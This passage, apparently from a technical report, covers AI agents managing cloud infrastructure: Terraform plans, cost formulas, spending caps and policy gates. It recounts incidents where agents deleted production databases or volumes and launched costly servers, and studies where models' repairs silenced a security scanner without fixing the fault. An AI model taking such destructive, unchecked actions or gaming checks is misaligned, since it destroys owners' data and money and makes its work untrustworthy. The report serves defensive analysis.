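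A wrong state file causes worse errors. A freeCodeCamp tutorial describes two engineers who change the same infrastructure at the same time. Both changes reach AWS, but the final state file has no record of a new subnet, so the next plan proposes to build it again. Terraform can prevent this by locking the state file until the first engineer's run has finished. A lock doesn't help if someone supplies the wrong file, as happened at DataTalks.Club.

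Some options can also make a plan less accurate. With `-refresh=false`, Terraform saves time by not reading live resources, but HashiCorp warns that the plan may be incomplete or incorrect. The `-target` option limits the plan to chosen resources and their dependencies. HashiCorp advises against using it routinely because drift in other resources can go unnoticed. An agent might reasonably use either option to get a faster plan in a large project, so anyone reading the plan needs to know which options produced it.

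Even a correct plan can go out of date before it runs. HashiCorp advises users to check the final plan again, because other changes made in the meantime can alter its effect. Saving the plan to a file helps, since Terraform will then make only the listed changes and won't run the plan if the state file has changed since it was saved. But a change made by hand in the web console doesn't alter the state file, so this check doesn't detect it. Terraform also runs a saved plan without asking for approval, so an agent that can both save and apply a plan can change infrastructure without the usual "yes" prompt.

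Terraform creates nothing while it plans, so some errors from the provider's live API may not appear until it applies the plan. For example, a quota may be full, a name may be taken, or the credential may lack permission to create the resource. When a run fails halfway, Terraform leaves the completed steps in place. In the shop's case, the plan correctly lists two steps, destroying the old database and then creating the new one. If AWS has no machines of the requested type available after the first step, the shop has no database at all.

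Plans also leave out everything that isn't in the tool's own record. Suppose the shop's accountant uses a program that reads the database at its old address. The program will stop working after the replacement, but it belongs to another company, so no plan for the shop could list it. Similarly, if the agent in the DN42 case gave each stack a new name, every change set would have correctly listed a full set of new servers but left out the duplicates already running.

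Many direct commands have no preview. AWS's virtual server service, EC2, accepts a "dry run" option on many requests, but it only checks whether the caller has permission. The agent at PocketOS had permission to delete the volume, so such a check would have passed. This gap matters because agents tend to choose the command line over infrastructure as code, as AWS has observed.

### When the agent has to do the comparing

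Without a preview, an agent can compare the live system with the intended configuration itself. Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues (2026), in *RIVA*, tested how reliable this is when one of the agent's tools is broken. In the benchmark they used, an agent has to detect, locate or explain faults introduced into small running cloud applications. In some runs, a tool for reading logs or measurements returned empty text without reporting an error, which an agent can easily take as evidence that nothing is wrong.

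RIVA divides the work between two agents, one that devises and runs checks and one that interprets the results. The second agent cannot reach a conclusion about a setting until two different tools have tested it. With working tools, RIVA completed 43.8% of the tasks, compared with 28% for a single agent. With a faulty tool, RIVA completed 50.0% and the single agent 27.3%.

RIVA did better with a broken tool than with working ones, which should not happen, so the averages are probably noisy. All the agents used one open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, and stronger models might do much better. Still, checking a reading in a second way takes little extra work, and it would help catch a mistaken target as well as a broken tool.

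### The plan at DataTalks.Club

In the DataTalks.Club case, the agent ran `terraform destroy` on a state file that Grigorev thought listed only duplicates, but it also listed the production system. Terraform did what HashiCorp's tutorial on the command, *Destroy infrastructure*, describes, although Fortune (2026) wrote that a setup mistake had "confused the automation" about what was real.

The plan would have listed the database and everything else that Grigorev later found missing, including the bastion host, a machine through which administrators log in. It would have ended with a line like "0 to add, 0 to change, 60 to destroy", though the real number of deletions is unknown.

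The duplicates and the originals probably had the same addresses, because the agent had made the duplicates by running much the same configuration with an empty state file. An entry such as `aws_db_instance.production` could have meant either one. To tell them apart, Grigorev would have needed to compare the IDs with those in the AWS console, or notice that the list was too long for a run he had stopped partway through. The presence of a database on the list would have been a good reason to stop and check.

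The loss of the snapshots would have been even harder to spot. Terraform's standard resource for an AWS database has a setting called `delete_automated_backups`, which is on by default. If Grigorev was using that resource and had not changed the setting, the plan would have included `delete_automated_backups = true -> null` among dozens of other attributes. That notation means only that the setting will be removed along with the database. A reader would have to know that the current value, `true`, causes AWS to delete the automated backups too.

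So a plan would have given Grigorev a fair chance of saving the database, but he would still have needed to know which IDs belonged to production and what AWS does with backups. An agent reading the same plan would need to know those things too.

### Evidence on infrastructure code written by models

The studies below examined infrastructure code that models wrote, but none ran a plan against a live account. They therefore don't measure how often a plan would have revealed a harmful change, though they do show what less demanding checks miss.

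*TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026) tested whether a repair that passes a security scan also fixes the fault. The researchers gave three models a Terraform file and one warning from Checkov, a program that searches configuration files for security problems, and asked for a minimal fix. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all old models by late 2026, each produced 96 repairs, 28 for files with a planted fault and 68 for files from public repositories. The researchers then ran Checkov again, checked that the code was valid and tried to produce a plan with made-up credentials and no real cloud.

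Gemini's repairs removed the warning in 80 of 96 cases (83.3%), but only 38 (39.6%) produced a plan. Much of that gap arose because the test environment could not load components that many of the public files needed. With extra scaffolding, the researchers could compare plans for 45 of the 68 public files, up from 14.

People then reviewed the repairs with comparable plans. Gemini had properly fixed all 23 planted faults, but in 10 of the original 14 public files it had left the fault in place, even though the warning was gone and the plan had succeeded. The other two models did the same in 9 and 8 of those files. Alsaid and colleagues call these "deceptive fixes", but they found no evidence that the models intended to deceive.

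In the typical case described, a policy uses an asterisk to grant access to every resource. The model rearranges the policy so that the scanner no longer matches it, without removing the asterisk. The plan succeeds because Terraform doesn't check whether a permission is wise, but anyone who reads the plan can still see the asterisk.

The result of 10 out of 14 needs a good deal of caution. Nine of the ten cases involve one Checkov rule, CKV2_AWS_11, which the paper describes as a test for these asterisks. Palo Alto Networks' *AWS VPC Flow Logs not enabled misconfiguration detected in code* describes the rule with the matching number as a check on whether a network keeps logs of its traffic. Palo Alto Networks owns the company that created Checkov, so the two are probably the same rule, in which case the paper has misdescribed the check behind its main result. The result also disappeared in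 the 31 public files that became testable with the scaffolding, where 28 repairs were sound, 3 failed to remove the warning, and none was "deceptive". Across both groups, the rate is 10 out of 45, or 22%.

*IaC-Guard-V* (Chauhan, 2026) tested newer models on 50 Terraform and 20 Kubernetes files, each with a known fault. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick each tried to repair every file in three ways, for a total of 630 runs. A repair passed if Checkov could parse the file, no longer reported the target fault and reported no new kind of fault.

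On the Terraform files, every repair was readable code, but only 32–50% passed when the model had a single attempt. In one failure, the scanner had flagged unencrypted disks, and Sonnet turned off the server's public address instead of encrypting them. When the models received the scanner's results and had up to two more attempts, 68–92% passed. On the Kubernetes files, both Claude models passed every time, even with one attempt.

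The instructions partly explain the weak single-attempt results. In one of the two single-attempt methods, Chauhan told the model to fix the security problem without saying which one the scanner had found. But the Terraform results got worse when the prompt named the rule and required a structured answer. Feedback did improve the results, but only as measured by the same scanner that supplied the feedback.

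Missing encryption was the easiest fault to repair, with a 97% pass rate after feedback, because the fix is often one added setting. The shop's one-word edit is this kind of repair. Chauhan's method would pass it because none of the checks involves a plan or an existing database. TerraProbe would probably miss the danger too, because it ran plans with no real resources behind them, so the plan would show a new encrypted database.

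Repeated repair can also undo earlier work. In *Does Fixing Break Security?*, Agyekum and Santos (2026) followed 5,968 attempts to write Terraform code and improve it over up to five rounds of feedback, using two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large. In 13.8% of the attempts, a security check that had passed later failed for at least one resource. The share was 3.3% when counting only checks that went from passing everywhere to failing everywhere. In 79% of the transitions where a check got worse on the looser count, the model had restructured the resources. Restructuring resources on a live system carries a second risk, because Terraform treats a resource with a new address as a new resource.

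*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) is the largest study. It covers 349,156 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project's maintainers can accept or refuse, from 49,241 public repositories between January 2025 and May 2026. The study distinguishes "disclosed" agents, which submit requests openly, from "silent" agents, whose work a developer or a bot submits but which leave traces in the code history. Requests from both kinds of agent rose from fewer than 100 a month before May 2025 to 8,057 in May 2026.

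A language model labelled most of the changes, and people audited a sample to correct for its errors. One label covered changes that would or might destroy or replace a resource that holds data. It applied to 8.5% of requests from humans, 4.5% of those from silent agents and 1.6% of those from disclosed agents.

These figures do not show that agents are more careful. The sample used to test the labels contained only three destructive changes, so nobody knows how accurate the destructive label is, and Barrak and colleagues treat it as tentative. Disclosed agents also create new infrastructure more often than people do (34.0% of their requests, against 21.4%), and a new system has no data to lose. About a quarter of agents' requests to remove resources or move them to another platform or tool were labeled destructive.

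The model also assigned its labels from the changed text, without access to anyone's state file. From the text alone, it is impossible to tell whether the shop's edit creates a new encrypted database or destroys one full of data. Pull requests also never include the commands that agents send straight to a cloud provider.

The size of a request may matter more for review. The median request from a silent agent changed 302 lines, compared with 71 for a person. A larger edit will often produce a longer plan, where a reviewer can more easily miss a single `# forces replacement`.

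Barrak and colleagues also compared 2,645 pairs of agent and human requests from the same repositories, looking for wasteful or fragile design. They found it in 10.4% of the agents' requests and 10.3% of the human ones. The most common problem in both groups was a configuration with no shared remote location for its state file, which 7.7% of the agents' requests and 7.6% of the human ones introduced. Grigorev's trouble began with the same problem, a state file kept on one computer.

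## Estimating cost beforehand and limiting it

Previews list the resources an action will create, change or delete, but most leave out the cost. To estimate it, an agent or its owner has to combine the list with the provider's prices and with guesses about how long each resource will run and how much people will use it. Those guesses can be badly wrong, so owners also set limits that stop spending partway through the month. Many limits depend on billing data that arrives late, and some save money by deleting resources.

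### The cost formula

A cloud bill is the sum of two kinds of charge:

```
cost = sum of (price per hour × quantity × hours running)
     + sum of (price per unit of use × units used)
```

The first line covers resources that cost money whether or not anyone uses them, such as servers, databases and disks. The second covers usage, such as gigabytes sent to the internet, runs of a small program, or tokens (the word fragments model providers use to measure text).

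The online shop's extra server costs $0.10 an hour, or $73 for a month of 730 hours. If visitors download 200 gigabytes from it and the provider charges $0.09 per gigabyte, that adds $18. If a popular website links to one of the shop's videos and visitors download 20,000 gigabytes, the downloads add $1,800, even though the agent's action is the same.

An agent can look up prices and quantities before it acts, but how long a resource will run is harder to predict because it depends on when somebody deletes it. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 On-Demand Pricing*, customers pay for servers by the hour or second, with a minimum of 60 seconds, so a mistaken launch costs little if someone notices it quickly. A server priced at $2.77 an hour costs 46 cents if it runs for ten minutes and about $2,000 if it is forgotten for a month.

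### Pricing a Terraform plan

Infracost, an open-source tool, applies this formula to infrastructure as code before anyone deploys it:

1. It reads the configuration files, or a Terraform plan saved as structured data, and lists the resources.
2. It splits each resource into the parts that the provider charges for. For a database, these include hours of computing and gigabytes of storage.
3. It looks up the price of each part in the chosen region.
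4. It multiplies the hourly prices by 730, adds everything up and shows how the monthly total would change.

Suppose the shop's agent moves the database from `db.t4g.medium` to `db.t4g.large`, and the price rises from $0.065 to $0.129 an hour. The tool would report an increase of about $47 a month, which is accurate as long as the database keeps running.

The tool would report no change in cost for the one-word edit that turns on encryption, since an encrypted database costs the same as an unencrypted one. But the edit destroys the customers' orders, so an agent that treated a low cost estimate as a sign of low risk would misjudge it.

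Estimates of usage charges are less reliable, because a plan doesn't contain them. If the plan includes a small program that runs on demand, Infracost can give the price per million runs, but the user has to supply the number of runs. For an existing system, the user can take a reasonable figure from last month's records, but for a new one they have to guess.

AWS makes the same kind of guess in its documentation. For a package that helps customers deploy agents, it gives sample costs of $22 a month for a tool server, $55 for a single agent and $109 for a workflow with three agents, assuming about 100 calls or conversations a day for each. That is plausible when people are asking the questions, but an agent stuck in a loop could make 100 calls a minute, 1,440 times as many. If $10 of the $22 depended on the number of calls, that part would grow to $14,400 a month.

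An agent's own model use is also hard to forecast, because the cost per step grows during the task. The model normally receives the whole conversation again at every step, including the results of earlier tool calls. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs*, a page of design advice, calls this growth "a compounding cost driver". If each step adds k tokens, the model has read this many after n steps:

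k + 2k + 3k + … + nk = k × n(n + 1) / 2

If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads 2.55 million tokens over a 50-step task and 10.1 million over a 100-step task. An agent that expects 50 steps and needs 100 will underestimate its reading cost by a factor of about four. Many providers charge less for text the model has already read, but the cost still rises faster than the number of steps.

The length of a request is also a poor guide to its cost. Nambi (2026) points out in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* that a five-word prompt can start complex and expensive operations.

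### The DN42 bill at list prices

The five servers in the DN42 case account for only a small part of the $6,531.30 bill. AWS lists the m8g.12xlarge with 48 virtual processors, 192 GiB of memory and no built-in disk. Its price is probably between those of two similar servers. Holori's *AWS m7g.12xlarge Price* gives $1.9584 an hour for the previous generation, and Holori's *AWS m8gd.12xlarge Price* gives $2.7677 an hour for the same generation with a disk. Both prices are for AWS's Virginia region in mid-2026, and the agent may have used a different region.

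| Five servers | At the lower price | At the higher price |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | $9.79 | $13.84 |
| One day | $235 | $332 |
| One month | $7,148 | $10,102 |
| One day as a share of the bill | 3.6% | 5.1% |

Roughly $6,200 or more therefore came from something else. InfoQ gives the total without a breakdown, but there are a few likely sources.

The agent had applied its template repeatedly, and each copy would have included another five servers. If the bill was only for servers, the agent must have run 20 to 28 copies, or 100 to 140 servers, for the whole day. That seems too many, because AWS limits the number of processors an account can run in each region, and new accounts usually start far below the 4,800 that even 20 copies would need. The operator may have had an unusually high limit, or the copies may have been spread over several regions, but more likely the servers were only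 part of the cost.

Outgoing traffic alone could explain the rest. The agent's target scan rate was 20 gigabits per second, or 9,000 gigabytes an hour. AWS's usual US price for data sent to the internet starts at about $0.09 per gigabyte and falls with volume, so the first hour at that rate would cost about $810. Eight or nine hours would produce the missing amount. But it's unclear whether the agent ever reached that rate, and a full day at that rate would have cost about $14,700, more than twice the actual bill.

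Load balancers and on-demand programs have small base fees plus charges for traffic or use. The bill may also include things the operator was already running.

An estimate covering only the first five servers would have been far too low but still useful. It would have shown a cost of at least $7,000 a month for a job that, by the community's estimate, a $5 server could do. The agent or its operator could have stopped at that point without knowing anything about traffic.

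### How far spending can run past a limit

A limit takes effect only after the provider has measured the spending and someone, or some program, has responded. Meanwhile the spending continues. If it continues at a steady rate, the overshoot is:

overshoot = r × (d + h) + f

Here r is the spending rate in dollars per hour, d is the delay before spending appears in the data, h is the time needed to react, and f is the cost of requests already running that the provider lets finish.

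The DN42 bill averages about $272 an hour over 24 hours. At that rate, with an automatic response and nothing left to finish, a 24-hour delay would cause an overshoot of about $6,530, and a 10-minute delay about $45.

Reaction time matters most when alerts arrive quickly. If an alert arrives after 10 minutes and a person takes another hour to stop the agent, the overshoot is $317. If the alert arrives at night and the person sleeps for eight hours before stopping the agent, the overshoot is about $2,220. If the alert takes 24 hours to arrive, an extra hour of reaction time adds only 4% to the overshoot.

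The formula can also be used to set the cap. An owner who can afford $500 should set an automatic cap with a 10-minute delay at about $455. With a 24-hour delay, no cap would keep this agent within $500, because the overshoot alone is 13 times that amount. The owner would have to lower the spending rate, r. To keep a day's overshoot under $100, r can be at most $4.17 an hour, which would pay for only one or two of the DN42 servers.

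An agent that keeps adding resources will overshoot by more than the formula predicts. Suppose it adds a $10-an-hour stack every hour. If the hourly rate is treated as rising smoothly, total spending after t hours is 5t² dollars. Spending passes $100 after about four and a half hours, when the rate is $45 an hour. With a 24-hour delay, the formula predicts a final bill of about $1,170, but the actual bill would be about $4,050 because the agent would keep adding stacks throughout the delay.

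Measuring spending more often can itself cost money. Snowflake's *Cost management* (2025) explains that customers of the data storage and analysis service can have their budgets updated every hour, but this raises the budget's computing costs. The extra cost is easier to justify for an account that an agent can use freely than for one with a steady workload.

### When each limit acts

| Control | When it acts | What can continue |
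|---|---|---|
| AWS Budgets | After billing data arrives, up to a day late | Everything, unless the owner has set up an automatic action |
| AWS launch alerts | Minutes after a request to create something | Everything, until someone responds |
| Google Cloud spend caps | Within minutes for AI services | Requests in progress, virtual machines, storage |
| AWS spend limits | 7, 5 and 4 days before the forecast date, if the owner chooses, and again at the limit | Most active resources, until the limit |
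| Bedrock Gateway budgets | Before a request reaches the model | Servers and other services outside Bedrock |
| Amazon Braket limits | Before a task exists | Simulators, notebooks and some other jobs |
| Quotas and account policies | When the request arrives | Everything already running |

AWS Budgets is the oldest and slowest of the spending controls in the table. In its basic form, it sends a message when recorded or forecast spending passes a chosen amount. AWS re:Post's *Governing Amazon Bedrock costs* recommends messages at 50%, 80% and 100% of the budget, but warns that "Alerts alone do not stop spend." Since October 2020, according to AWS's *Document history*, a budget can also run an action on the customer's behalf, such as attaching a policy that forbids new requests or stopping certain servers. These actions use the same delayed data as the messages, though, and a policy against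 new requests doesn't turn off servers already running.

An alert triggered by a server launch avoids the billing delay. AWS records API calls in a log called CloudTrail, usually within minutes, so a program can watch the log for new servers above a certain size. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, recommends such alerts, with budgets as a safety net. If the DN42 operator had received one 15 minutes after the first five servers started, the servers would have cost about $3 by then. A person or program must respond to the alert, and it covers only the requests that someone thought to watch for.

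Some companies build their own limits with the provider's tools. HKU SPACE's *Tokenomics at scale* describes a system at Jamf, which makes software for managing Apple devices. A program regularly lists the employees whose spending on AI models has passed a daily threshold and updates a policy that restricts them. It rebuilds the whole list each time, so running it twice does no harm and the next run makes up for a missed one. The restriction ends after midnight, and engineers who need a higher limit can request one through a chat command.

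#### Google Cloud's spend caps

Google Cloud announced its spend caps as a public preview on 28 July 2026. Nambi says the cap takes effect within minutes for AI services. The cap is faster than ordinary billing data because Google estimates spending from usage and list prices. The estimate doesn't include discounts, so a customer who pays 30% less than list price will reach a $1,000 cap after spending $700.

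Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* lists four eligible services: the Gemini API, an agent platform formerly called Vertex AI, and two services that run customers' programs on demand, Cloud Run and Cloud Run functions. Each cap applies to one service in one project. Virtual machines are not on the list, so these caps would not have stopped the DN42 servers. Even for an eligible service, requests in progress when the cap takes effect still run to completion, persistent resources keep adding charges, and the customer pays for any spending above the cap. If 200 requests are running at that point and each costs another $0.50 to finish, f in the formula is $100.

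The cap lifts automatically at the start of the next month, although Nambi's announcement says that the block stays until someone lifts it. If a faulty program is still repeating its request, spending will resume on the first. If someone lifts the cap by hand, it will not trigger again that month unless they also raise the amount. An agent with permission to edit budgets could lift the cap itself, so the agent should not have that permission.

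#### AWS's spend limits

AWS's newer spend limits, in limited release in 2026, apply to a whole project. The owner sets a monthly maximum, and AWS pauses all the project's resources when its costs reach that amount. AWS intends the limits mainly for experiments and learning, and for production systems whose owners can accept a short pause.

Three optional controls act earlier, based on a forecast of when the project will reach its limit. AWS can stop new resources from launching about seven days before that date, pause idle resources at five days, and pause the most expensive active ones at four days.

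This schedule works for a bill that grows slowly, such as the one from the shop's forgotten weekend server. It gives much less protection against an agent that suddenly spends $272 an hour. At that rate, a project would reach a $500 limit in under two hours, with no seven-day warning.

AWS and Google also differ on who pays for the overshoot. Google bills the customer for it. AWS describes the limit as the most a customer will pay, and its rules for reactivating a paused project mention usage "that was not charged". This suggests AWS doesn't charge for the overshoot while the project stays paused, but counts it when the owner sets a new limit to restart the project.

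AWS also sets a minimum for the limit, which is $20 or a cautious estimate of the project's likely spending, whichever is higher. Someone who discovers 100 servers in an account therefore can't stop them by setting a $50 limit, and has to turn servers off before setting one that low.

#### Checks before the money is spent

At the start of December 2026, AWS announced spending limits for Amazon Bedrock, its service for running AI models from several companies. Administrators can give each user or group a dollar budget. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock新增成本控制与智能路由功能* (2026), Bedrock Gateway enforces these budgets before a request reaches the model, but Kelly (2026) writes in *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls* that administrators "are able to issue a block" once a limit is reached. If they have to do this by hand, the block will be delayed by their reaction time, so customers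 should check how their limits work.

A gateway can't know the exact cost of a request before the model runs, because the length of the answer is still unknown, but it can calculate a maximum. It can count the input tokens, and the request can limit the output tokens. With 20,000 input tokens at $5 per million and at most 4,000 output tokens at $25 per million, the request can't cost more than $0.20. AWS introduced a router that chooses a suitable model for each request. According to EconoTimes' *AWS Expands Bedrock With Access Controls* (2026), the router can cut costs by up to half compared with always using the strongest model. Routing makes the cost harder to predict, but the maximum can still be calculated from the prices of the most expensive model the router might choose.

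Amazon Braket, which rents out time on quantum computers, has the strictest limit of those in the table. The service rejects a task before creating it if the task would exceed the remaining budget (AWS, *Amazon Braket introduces spending limits feature for quantum processing units*, 2025). It can estimate the cost beforehand because the request includes the number of times to run the program, which is the main quantity in the cost formula. If a task costs $0.30 plus $0.01 per run, 1,000 runs will cost $10.30, so a customer with $10 left cannot start it.

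An ordinary request for a server has no end date, so the provider cannot calculate its total cost in this way. An owner could add one by requiring every server an agent creates to shut down after 24 hours. A program could then reserve the full cost before the launch. For the five DN42 servers, that would be at most $332, plus traffic. The program has to reserve the money when it checks the budget. Otherwise, with $400 left, two agents could each request $332, pass the check at the same time and spend $664.

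Quotas limit the spending rate, r, though providers set them mainly to share capacity among customers. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock expands support for Service Quotas* describes limits on the input and output tokens that each model may process per minute. With a quota of 100,000 output tokens a minute at $25 per million, output can cost at most $150 an hour. That is still $3,600 a day, so a quota is a poor substitute for a budget. An agent with broad permissions may also be able to request a higher quota itself.

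Schmidt also recommends a policy that blocks expensive server types in the accounts that agents use. In AWS, an organisation can impose such a policy on a whole account, so even an agent with full permissions inside the account cannot get around it. The policy would have stopped the DN42 agent from launching any of its 48-processor machines. The agent might have launched many small ones instead, because the policy limits the price of each server but not the number of servers. A quota on the total number of processors would also limit how many small servers an agent could launch.

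AWS also recommends separate limits for each step, task and day, enforced outside the agent's program. A step limit can catch a single very large request, and a daily limit catches many smaller ones that add up. As spending approaches a limit, a system can slow the agent down before stopping it. This reduces r, so spending will overshoot the limit by less even if the cap takes effect late.

### Why a token limit leaves out the servers

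Many cost controls for agents count tokens, because the model provider measures them immediately. But the number of tokens an agent uses to start a server has almost no relation to what the server costs. "Launch five m8g.12xlarge servers" uses a few dozen tokens, which cost a tiny fraction of a cent. Together, the servers then cost about $10 to $14 an hour, even if the agent uses no more tokens.

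A token limit could make matters worse. If it stops an agent before the agent deletes its servers, they keep running with nobody in charge of them. A limit on an agent that creates resources therefore also needs a safeguard that works after the agent has stopped, such as an expiry date on each resource.

DoiT's *More tokens, less money* reports a test from August 2026 in which the three agents that used the most tokens were the three cheapest, and the three that used the fewest were the most expensive. Each agent ran continuously on Fargate, an AWS service that rents computing power for containers. Fargate made up 57–80% of the daily cost for the three workloads with full breakdowns, and as little as 26% for a lighter one. The test covered a single day in a test account, and DoiT sells software for analysing cloud costs. The test shows that token counts can be a bad guide to cost, though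 an agent that ran only briefly and sent huge prompts could easily have produced the opposite result.

InfoQ reports that a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month was charged $14,000 for a single day. Attackers had stolen access keys from one of its servers and used them to run Claude models on Bedrock. The agency had been experimenting with a chatbot based on Haiku, a small and cheap Claude model, and had expected to pay less than $100. But the keys gave full access to Bedrock, and in 2025 AWS had removed the setting that let customers turn on models one by one, so the expensive models were available too.

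Thieves ran up this bill, but a faulty agent with the same keys could have done the same. The charges averaged $583 an hour, more than twice the DN42 agent's rate, and required no new servers. A dollar limit on model use would have helped, as would keys that worked only with Haiku. A policy against large servers or an alert on server launches would not have stopped the spending.

An owner who wants to limit an agent's total cost needs at least one control for model use and another for the resources the agent creates. That total can also be hard to work out afterwards. In DoiT's test, AWS's Cost Explorer combined all the agents into one row, so the owner could not see which agent was expensive.

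### What a cap can break

When a cap takes effect, the provider changes the infrastructure, and that change has consequences of its own. In AWS's spend limits, the most drastic steps are in the optional control for the resources that cost the most. AWS says that it will "pause" them, but for some resources this means deletion:

- **Servers:** AWS copies the attached disks to snapshots, then terminates the server and releases its fixed internet address.
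- **Databases:** AWS stops the database but keeps its data. The database restarts after seven days, and AWS stops it again if the limit is still at risk.
- **On-demand programs:** AWS disconnects whatever triggers them and leaves the code in place.
- **Reserved capacity for a Bedrock model:** AWS deletes the capacity. If the customer had trained a custom model, AWS deletes the model's weights, the numbers that the training produced.

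The owner can retrain a custom model if the training data still exists, but this may take days and cost more than the cap saved. The snapshots preserve a server's attached disks, but a disk built into the machine, like the one in an m8gd.12xlarge, loses its contents when the server is terminated. If the shop's payment company accepts requests only from the released address, payments will fail even after the owner has rebuilt the server.

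The most expensive active resource is often the one a business depends on most. In the shop's account, that might be the main database, and customers would notice its loss long before the loss of a forgotten test server.

Pausing only idle resources could still stop a server that the shop needs, because AWS judges idleness from measurements. It counts an ordinary server as idle if, over 14 days, its processor use never reached 5% and its network traffic stayed below 5 megabytes a day. A forgotten server may well fit that description, but a standby server kept for emergencies may fit it too, since it should do nothing until the main one fails.

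Even the mildest control, which only blocks new resources, could do serious damage at the wrong moment. If AWS's policy is blocking new databases when the shop's encryption edit is applied, Terraform will destroy the old database and then fail to create its replacement. An ordinary cap on the number of servers can similarly stop a busy website from adding machines. AWS warns that automatic scaling will not launch new servers while the control is active.

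If the project reaches the full limit, AWS stops everything but keeps the data. After 90 days without any action from the owner, it permanently deletes the data. A seasonal shop that AWS paused in early January would lose its records in early April, perhaps before the owner had checked the account again. By the definition in the first section, the pause becomes irreversible after 90 days unless the owner has a copy of the data elsewhere.

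Google's caps are less destructive because they block new use without deleting anything, but persistent resources keep costing money. The owner of each project has to decide whether a larger bill or an interruption would be worse, and the answer will differ between a student's experiment and a hospital's booking system. For a test project with nothing valuable in it, the harshest cap may be sensible.

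### When the billing data is wrong

A spending limit can also act on spending that never happened. From 16 to 18 July 2026, AWS showed customers inflated cost estimates. The Stack's *AWS admits bill error alarms failed to rouse engineering* (2026) reproduces the company's explanation that a configuration change had prevented updates to the unit-conversion data AWS uses to calculate charges. Some customers saw estimates in the trillions of dollars, while others saw wrong but believable increases, which would have been harder to dismiss.

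AWS's alarms detected the problem within eight minutes, but they didn't stop the calculation or alert the engineers, who learned about it from customers more than four hours later. Meanwhile, the false figures set off budget and anomaly alerts. DoiT (2026) warned that its separate monitoring service might also send false alerts because it relied on the same AWS data. Matching alerts from the two companies would have looked like independent confirmation, even though they came from the same mistake.

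Responding automatically to a cost estimate can do real damage if the estimate is wrong. Dina (2026), in *An AWS billing bug sent users estimated charges of up to $2.5 trillion*, reports that one user with $0.19 in charges received an estimate of $2.5 billion. AWS stressed that the error affected estimates and not actual bills, but an agent with orders to delete resources whenever the estimated bill passed a limit could have deleted everything in that user's account.

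Before deleting anything because of a cost alert, an agent can compare the bill with the list of running resources. An account with one small server cannot have spent a billion dollars overnight on servers. A believable increase is harder to check because traffic and model use don't appear in a list of servers, but API logs and usage measurements can often show whether anything changed. If they don't, the agent can block new spending and ask a person to check the bill, leaving existing data intact in the meantime.

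## Rules and reviews applied before an action runs

Previews and cost estimates describe what an action would do, but stopping it requires a gate, which is a check the action must pass before it runs. Some gates, covered in a later section, use a model's prediction of the outcome. Others compare the action with written rules, or leave the decision to a person or a second model.

Suppose the online shop has two databases. `shop-main` holds the customers' orders, and `shop-copy` is a copy that an engineer made for testing last spring. The owner tells the agent to "delete the old database". The agent lists both, finds that `shop-main` has the earlier creation date, and proposes this command:

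```
aws rds delete-db-instance \
  --db-instance-identifier shop-main \
  --skip-final-snapshot
```

AWS would delete the orders and, by default, the automatic backups. The last option tells AWS not to make a final copy first.

### Checks on the command itself

The check that needs the least computation tests whether a command is well formed. Althoubi (2026) built a program that does this for shell commands in *Look Before You Leap*. It parses the command without running it, looks for the named program on the machine, and compares each option with those in the program's help text. A check typically takes under 3 milliseconds.

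Althoubi tested the checker on 9,930 commands for 482 tools. One-fifth were valid commands from a public collection. The rest were invalid, split equally among commands with a nonexistent program, broken syntax, a made-up long option and a made-up short option. The checker rejected 95.8% of the invalid commands and 10.0% of the valid ones.

The syntax and program tests never rejected a valid command, and together they caught half of the invalid ones. But that share depends on the mix of errors Althoubi chose, and the two tests will catch far fewer errors if an agent mostly invents options. All 198 false alarms came from the options test, because the checker had failed to extract some real options from the help text.

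The command to delete `shop-main` passes all three tests because the program exists, the syntax is correct and both options are real. If the agent had written the nonexistent option `--skip-last-snapshot`, the checker would have rejected the command, but AWS's own tool would have too, so the orders would have been safe even without the checker. Althoubi states that the checker does not judge whether the intended change is correct.

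Mistakes in file edits can be worse, because a misplaced edit may run without reporting an error. Althoubi also tested 640 edits to 224 Python files. When an edit identified its target by line numbers and the file had since shifted by one line, the edit silently corrupted the file 99.1% of the time. Edits that named a function changed a different function with the same name in 12.7% of cases, even when the file had not shifted. Edits that quoted the exact text to replace never changed the wrong place, as long as the program rejected ambiguous matches.

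Terraform files probably have the same weakness. Suppose an agent means to turn off deletion protection for `shop-copy` on line 40, but a colleague has just added lines above it. Line 40 may now belong to `shop-main`. Quoting `deletion_protection = true` would not identify the right line either, because both databases have that line, so the agent has to quote the database's name as well.

### Rules about a single action

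A policy engine checks the contents of an action against rules the owner has written. Open Policy Agent, an open-source engine, can check a Terraform plan saved as structured data. The shop could use it to reject any plan that deletes a database. The same rule would catch the one-word encryption edit, because replacing the database includes deleting it. The rule would also have stopped the `terraform destroy` at DataTalks.Club, if the agent had been unable to run Terraform any other way.

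The shop's agent sent its command directly, so there was no plan to check. AgentCore policy, the automatic gate from the first section, checks tool calls instead. AWS's *Latest AgentCore innovations help customers build, deploy, and scale production-ready AI agents* (2025) introduced it as a control that works outside the agent's code. Calls pass through a gateway, which blocks each one unless a rule permits it. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains the rule language, Cedar. A rule permits or forbids a call, and a "forbid" always overrides a "permit". The gateway leaves a tool off the agent's list of tools if the rules could never permit it.

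A first attempt at a rule for the shop might look like this:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"DeleteDatabase",
  resource
)
when { context.input.environment == "test" };
```

The rule relies on the agent's model to fill in the value of `environment`, so an agent that mistakes production for a test system will enter "test" and the gateway will allow the deletion. The agent at PocketOS made a similar mistake when it guessed that a volume belonged only to staging. AWS points out that a model supplies the tool's inputs but cannot alter values from a user's login token.

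A safer rule would permit deletion only if the database's name is exactly `shop-copy`, which would block the mistaken command. But to write that rule, the owner has to decide beforehand which database is expendable, and the agent was missing that fact.

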